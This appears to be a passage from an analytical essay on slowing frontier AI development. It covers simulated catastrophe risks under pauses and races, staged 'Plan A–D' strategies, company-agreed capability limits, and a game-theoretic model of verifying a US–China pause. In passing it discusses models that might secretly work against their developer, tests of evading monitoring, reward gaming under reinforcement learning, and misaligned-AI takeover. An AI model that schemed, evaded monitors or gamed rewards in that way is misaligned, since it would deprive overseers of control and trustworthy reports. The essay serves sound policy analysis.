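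A pause stops the second kind of danger and gives safety knowledge time to build up. The benefit depends on how the leader uses its chips. Gan's equations imply that if the leader moves all its capability-research compute into safety research for 12 months, the danger of a given step falls to about a ninth of its original level. If it gives all its compute to customers instead, the danger falls only to about 60 percent of its original level, through safety learning that needs no dedicated compute.

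The follower keeps racing throughout, and its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's normal rate. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions. In one, the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both countries' systems, for example by intervening against the other's. In the other, both countries complete their takeoffs, and the follower's system remains dangerous until the follower finishes.

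| Leader's policy | Total if the first to finish ends the danger | From the leader | From the follower | Total if both complete takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, chips moved to safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, chips moved to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
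| 0.85% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

A pause with safety research cuts the risk from 80 percent to 29 percent if the leader can end the danger when it finishes, but only from 99 percent to 94 percent if it can't. These two cases roughly correspond to a world with Yudkowsky's pivotal act and a world without it. Gan assumes that the act happens and works, but doesn't model how.

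Under the more favourable assumption, a longer lead lowers the risk. If the follower learns half as much from the leader, a pause can last about three months longer, and the risk falls from 29 percent to 18 percent. The extra months account for about seven of those 11 percentage points.

Better safety work by the follower helps much more when both countries complete takeoff. If the follower's safety knowledge grows as fast as the leader's normally does, the risk after a 12-month pause falls from 94 percent to 62 percent. If the follower instead keeps its slower programme and adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. In these simulations, the leader's oversight therefore has little value unless the follower adopts its results.

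The best policy also depends on whether finishing first ends the danger. If it does, the leader should pause, do safety research and then move quickly. If it doesn't, the lowest risk in the table, 67 percent, occurs when the leader barely advances for almost four years. The follower then has less to learn from the leader, so it also progresses slowly and has more time for its own safety research. But the leader has lost its lead by the end, so it would have no time to respond to a surprise.

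The percentages depend heavily on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff by the leader alone were 25 percent instead of 75, the chance in a race would be 28 percent instead of 80.

### Why a late slowdown can raise the total

Two policies in the table lower the risk from the leader's own system but raise total risk when a follower is racing. The first, a risk ceiling, slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly risk below a limit. The second lets companies use a model for AI research only once it is a set number of months old. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling cuts the leader's risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule on older models cuts it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, total risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and to 87 percent under the rule on older models.

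This happens because both policies slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale. In a full-speed race, the follower is only about a third of the way up when the leader finishes, so the leader ends the danger before the follower reaches the most dangerous levels. If the leader slows down near the top, the follower has time to get there too. The world then has two highly capable systems, and the developer of the second has done less safety research.

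The increase therefore depends on the assumption that finishing first ends the danger. If both countries complete takeoff, the follower passes through the dangerous levels whatever the leader does. A risk ceiling then leaves the total at 99 percent, the same as in a race, and the rule on older models lowers it to 97 percent.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, arguing that the danger is greatest then and that more capable AI can help with safety research, which makes each month more useful. Gan's calculation holds the productivity of safety research constant at every level of AI capability, so it leaves out the second reason. If a month of research with near-superhuman AI were worth ten months with today's AI, a late pause could look much better than it does in the table.

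The group also recognises a case for slowing down earlier if security is poor, since rivals could steal or distil whatever the leader built.

The best time to pause also depends on how long takeoff lasts and how much AI speeds up safety research, and the leader would have to choose before knowing either. Gan finds that in an 18-month takeoff, a pause works best at the start. In a 36-month takeoff, the best pause begins almost 15 months in and leaves a 49 percent risk, compared with 87 percent for racing.

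### Plans for leads of different lengths

Since 2025, Greenblatt and members of the AI Futures Project have sorted strategies into four plans by who is willing to act and how much time that leaves for safety. Marsh summarises the plans in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China together | About ten years | A slow takeoff under an agreement |
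| B | The US government | A lead of at least a year | Research on alignment, using the most capable AI that people can still control |
| C | A leading company that is worried about the risks | A lead of one to 12 months | A pause before AI takes over the research |
| D | A few worried employees at a company that isn't | Almost none | Whatever those employees can do during the race |

Today's leads are too short for Plan B and fit Plan C best. Plan C divides the work into four phases.

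In the first of four phases, AI isn't yet capable enough to be a major danger, and the company prepares. The second begins when AI makes research staff about three times as productive. The company then needs safeguards against models that might secretly work against it, but it can also use those models for safety research. The third is a pause, which by default begins when AI is capable enough that it could run both AI research and safety research if it were trustworthy. The company uses most of its lead during this pause, trying to make the AI trustworthy. In the fourth, it hands control of further development to the AI.

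The company shouldn't use up its whole lead before handing over to the AI, because the AI would also need time to work safely on its successor. With a six-month lead, the company might pause for five months and leave one for the AI. A company with a one-month lead would have to do the same work in a few weeks.

Greenblatt and a co-author expect human understanding to limit how much a company can achieve during the pause. A more capable AI could produce safety research faster, but people would have to check that research before they could trust the AI. The plan therefore stops at a particular level of capability instead of making the AI as capable as possible. Greenblatt and the co-author think a takeover by a misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan.

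Plan C therefore assumes that much of the capping argument is right. With a lead of a few months, a careful company can reduce the risk but is unlikely to become confident that its system is safe. Under the plan, the company may still go ahead while the risk is substantial, because waiting would leave the decision to a less careful rival.

### The case against a long lead

If a short lead leaves too little time for oversight, a longer one might help. Anthropic hopes for a lead of one to two years, which it says would help the United States and its allies engage with Chinese experts on AI safety. A lead that long would make Plan B possible.

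A long lead would also give a great deal of power to whoever held it. Suppose a government suspects Aster's AGI of hiding flaws in the software it writes. If Birch has AGI too, the government can ask Birch's system to look for the flaws. If Aster is two years ahead, nobody outside the company may have a system that can find them. Customers who dislike Aster's terms would have no other supplier of AGI, and the government might come to depend on Aster too.

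The danger is similar if the government holds the lead. Marsh argues that Plan B concentrates power much more than Plan A, because leaders could claim that only they should have access to the best models and that openness would slow the country down. Both claims are easier to make during a race, when keeping the lead requires some secrecy.

A long lead could also provoke the rival. If China believed the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, it might escalate the conflict before that happened. Marsh considers war possible in that case. The leader could then lose the time it had hoped to spend on safety.

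Rivals are an imperfect check on a leader. They can expose its mistakes and limit its power, but competition also pushes every developer to take risks. If every developer's AI is misaligned, having several developers doesn't make people safer. Power may also be worse in a rival's hands than in the leader's, which is Anthropic's main reason for wanting democracies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

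A legislature can provide some of the scrutiny that would otherwise come from a rival. Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress with an expert staff and the power to demand confidential information from AI companies. Its members would come from different parties and hold different views, so one faction would find it harder to control than a small group of officials. Marsh thinks much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret, and the committee could make that harder to do. It could also start work before anyone has AGI, and its hearings wouldn't have to interrupt training runs.

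The conflict between safety and the balance of power is sharpest for a pivotal act. A developer that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could probably also stop them from building safe AI, or from opposing it in other ways. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 29 percent if the developer can stop others from building dangerous AI and 94 percent if it can't. The simulations count only catastrophic failures and loss of control over AI as bad outcomes, so a developer that kept its AI under control and used it to seize power would count as a success.

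## Oversight that binds the rivals too

Oversight has to cover the leader's rivals as well, because the leader's restraint gains only months and may not make their systems any safer. Which rivals a rule must cover depends on how long it has to last and how quickly each of them could catch up. A rule that has to last a month must cover other American companies, which were about two weeks apart in early 2026. A rule that has to last a year must also cover China, which might need about that long to catch up with a halted leader. A rule that has to last ten years must cover anyone who could build a frontier system by then.

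Replication time also limits how slow enforcement can be. If one party breaks the rule in secret, the others have to find out and respond before it gets too far ahead.

### Whom each kind of rule reaches

| Kind of rule | Another company in the same country | A foreign developer | People who use open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in one country | Yes | No | Only by stopping new releases from that country |
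| Limits agreed among companies | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if the signatories stop releasing weights |
| Agreement between states | Yes, through national law | Yes, if its government takes part | Only by stopping new releases from those states |

None of the three can recall model weights that are already public. OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will approach today's frontier and become widely available. Rules can therefore delay only abilities that haven't spread yet.

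A national law lets a company be careful without falling behind its domestic competitors. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei proposed one on 30 November 2026, as a minimum that other laws could go beyond. Anthropic had decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic. A company that waited 60 days alone could easily lose a two-week lead.

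Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait, and Gan estimates how much that could raise the risk. Without a foreign rival, the best fixed rule in the model lets American companies use 0.06 percent of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. With China racing, the same rule would let China take the lead in less than 14 months. The best fixed share that keeps American companies ahead is 2.5 percent, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, even if finishing first ends the danger.

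### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI soon called for an international organisation that could slow development if necessary.

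On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

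OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports an early count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was notably absent. If a company that close to the frontier also stayed out of a voluntary limit, it could overtake those that joined.

The signatories don't estimate how quickly a defector could pull ahead. They write that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, which implies that rivals are close enough to benefit if one did. They also write that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. If the speed-up were large, a defector could be far ahead before governments had built a monitoring system. That is a good reason to start building one now, even without an exact estimate.

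Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it understates the danger, and that human security measures would be futile once AI began improving itself in earnest. If Soares is right, tools for pacing development will help only if governments use them before that point.

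### Limits agreed among companies

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that companies could adopt themselves. It would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls as models improve.

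Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, while acknowledging that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

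Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offers to collaborate and publishes Anthropic's losses, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability without changing it. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

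| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan adds that companies could game the measure and that it could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. A limit on training compute could also fail. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

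Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the companies, and a wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Neither they nor Kaplan estimate how fast a cheater could pull ahead. Without an inspector, the proposal works only if a cheater would gain little before the others noticed, which is unlikely with leads of about two weeks.

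Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping its word. Anthropic says it postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Competition law is another obstacle. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, expects it to complicate any joint slowdown.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement between states is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. Its aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

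In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI advance under a shared limit, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries could do this without trusting each other. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit.

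The monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computing power, either with remote kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

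The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It estimates that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Gan's assumption that four times the compute gives twice the pace of research makes that plausible. In the scenario, a hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while open projects use about 100 million for AI research. With one two-hundredth of the compute, the hidden project would work at about one fourteenth of the speed, so it would need about 14 years to do what the open projects do in one.

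A hidden project could also learn from the open ones, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The plan therefore tries to make most progress come from extra compute, which a hidden project can't copy. Critics object that someone might still find a much more efficient way to train AI, and a hidden project could then succeed with only a few chips. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs needing little compute have been rare. That is some reassurance, but a few years' record is weak evidence about a plan that has to work for more than ten. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan's developers admit to "substantial uncertainty" about their estimates for hidden projects.

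### Gan's agreement game

Gan asks whether two countries would voluntarily keep a pause. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, but either can break out by secretly resuming capability research. Gan gives each country these payoffs, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

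Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, split equally between the two countries unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets $0.9\times(1+2)-0.2=2.5$. If both advance, each gets $0.6\times(1+2)-0.8=1.0$. A country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so without monitoring both advance, although both would prefer that both pause.

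Monitoring can change this if a country that catches its rival cheating still has time to restart. Gan calls that time the response window. When the follower cheats, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The window shrinks during the pause. The capability gap stays the same because neither country is advancing, but both keep adding chips. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a follower that waits a year before cheating can do its own research twice as fast, and one that waits two years, four times as fast.

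In the formula for catch-up time, $\ln(1+u)/\delta$, doubling the follower's own research halves $u$. In the 12-month case, where $u$ is about 3.9 and $\delta$ about 0.133, that cuts the catch-up time to 8.2 months. Doubling the research again cuts it to 5.1. Gan's full model gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The catch-up time doesn't halve each year because the follower doesn't learn from the leader any faster.

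Suppose monitors would discover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month. The chance that a cheater escapes detection throughout a window of $w$ months is $e^{-mw}$. It then gets 3.2. If the monitors catch it in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})\le 2.5, \quad\text{which means}\quad m\ge\frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w}=\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

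Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. Each country loses $27m$ from monitoring and gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will accept an $m$ above $1.5/27$, or 0.056. The monitoring needed stays within that limit only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time to discover cheating | Cost of monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
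|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would burden each country more than the agreement benefits it.

In this example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, far more than the countries are willing to pay for.

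### What moves the date

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The changes below show which inputs matter most.

| Change | Voluntary cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
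| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | Month 19.1 |

Equal safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's model, it reduces the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring.

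Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months. However, Gan's cheater can use all its normal research compute, while a cheater under Plan A would have only hidden chips. A follower with 1.5 percent of its usual research compute would do its own research at about 12 percent of its usual pace. It would need about 26 months to reach the frozen frontier instead of 12, by the simple formula. The window would hardly shrink if the follower couldn't add to its hidden chips. Auditing chips could therefore make an agreement last much longer than monitoring alone would.

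### Why near-equal rivals have the hardest case

A large lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating, especially if the follower depends on the leader's research. With a six-month lag, cooperation can last until month 18.9 if the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader, but only until month 2.5 if it gets 41 percent. An agreement with China would therefore be easier to sustain while Chinese developers still depend heavily on American research.

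A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive for an agreement to start. If monitoring cost half as much, the window would need to be only 3.4 months. Cooperation could begin, but under Gan's equations it would last about five months.

If the two countries are exactly level, a cheater is ahead at once. When any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring is enough. When only a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the window after $d$ months of the pause is

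$$12\log_2\left(1+2^{-d/12}\right)\text{ months.}$$

The first developer's lead starts at 12 months and falls to 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. Cooperation can last until month 12.4, but it can't start if a lead worth six months is decisive.

The leading American companies are close to this case, which weakens limits that rely on their promises. A government can help because it can still punish a cheater that has already gotten ahead. In Gan's game, the only penalty for cheating is that the rival restarts. A regulator could fine the company or shut down the forbidden model months later, but no regulator has that power over the United States and China.

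### Whether states would accept an agreement

Monitors would have to check what declared data centres are doing and make sure nobody is hiding others. Astral Codex Ten puts the development time for the monitoring equipment at one or two years, longer than almost any current estimate of the lead, so governments would have to start developing it before they knew whether they needed it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also thinks early research would reduce the costs and security concerns of verification. But he warns that technical and political barriers will make some activities hard to verify, and that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons face severe political problems.

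Detecting cheating helps only if someone then acts on it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no real decision procedures. This gap is serious because, in Gan's example, each month the leader needs to restart shortens cooperation by about four months.

States might also refuse to take part. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the countries that would host data centres as convenient land rather than as governments with their own interests. Friedman also thinks deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. More modest steps might be easier to agree on, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for the most dangerous abilities and limited access to civilian data centres.

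The leader has the most to lose from a tie. Astral Codex Ten argues that China could accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race, but being ahead makes the deal less attractive to the United States. Suppose, in Gan's game, that the leader would get half the control under an agreement but expects 90 percent of it in a race. Racing is then worth 1.96 to the leader instead of 1.0. The agreement is worth 2.5, so the leader still prefers it, but would pay for less than a third of the monitoring needed to deter its own cheating. The agreement therefore fails.

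A pause also delays whatever good AI could do, and it has diminishing returns. If finishing first ends the danger, a 12-month mutual pause lowers Gan's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent, compared with 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. But a mutual pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7 percent after 24 months, 2.3 percent after 36 and 1.5 percent after 48. If both countries complete their takeoffs, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent chance, because the follower does less safety research.

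Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay gives nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers more time to happen. The agreement also might not last. The nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years, and the New START arms treaty expired in 2026.

### Whether a race is safer

The case for racing depends on the losing side accepting defeat rather than sabotaging or attacking the leader's data centres first. The leader's largest data centres are the size of small cities, so they would be hard to hide in a race too. Friedman's warning about vulnerable data centres therefore counts against racing as well as Plan A.

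Adding a risk of war makes an agreement more attractive in Gan's game, up to a point. If that risk raises the chance of catastrophe in a race from 40 to 50 percent, racing is worth 0.7. Both countries will then pay for more monitoring, and cooperation can last until about month 28. At 55 percent, however, racing is worth 0.55, less than the 0.6 that a country gets by staying paused while its rival advances. A country that caught its rival cheating would therefore do better to stay paused. The rival would know this, so monitoring would no longer deter cheating.

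Gan finds the same problem when using the 80 percent risk from the takeoff simulations. At first the leader would fear a race too much to restart. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat to restart credible, and cooperation could then last until month 10.4.

Plan A's kill switches would also let the leader disable the cheater's new data centres without entering a race, though the cheater might treat that as an attack.
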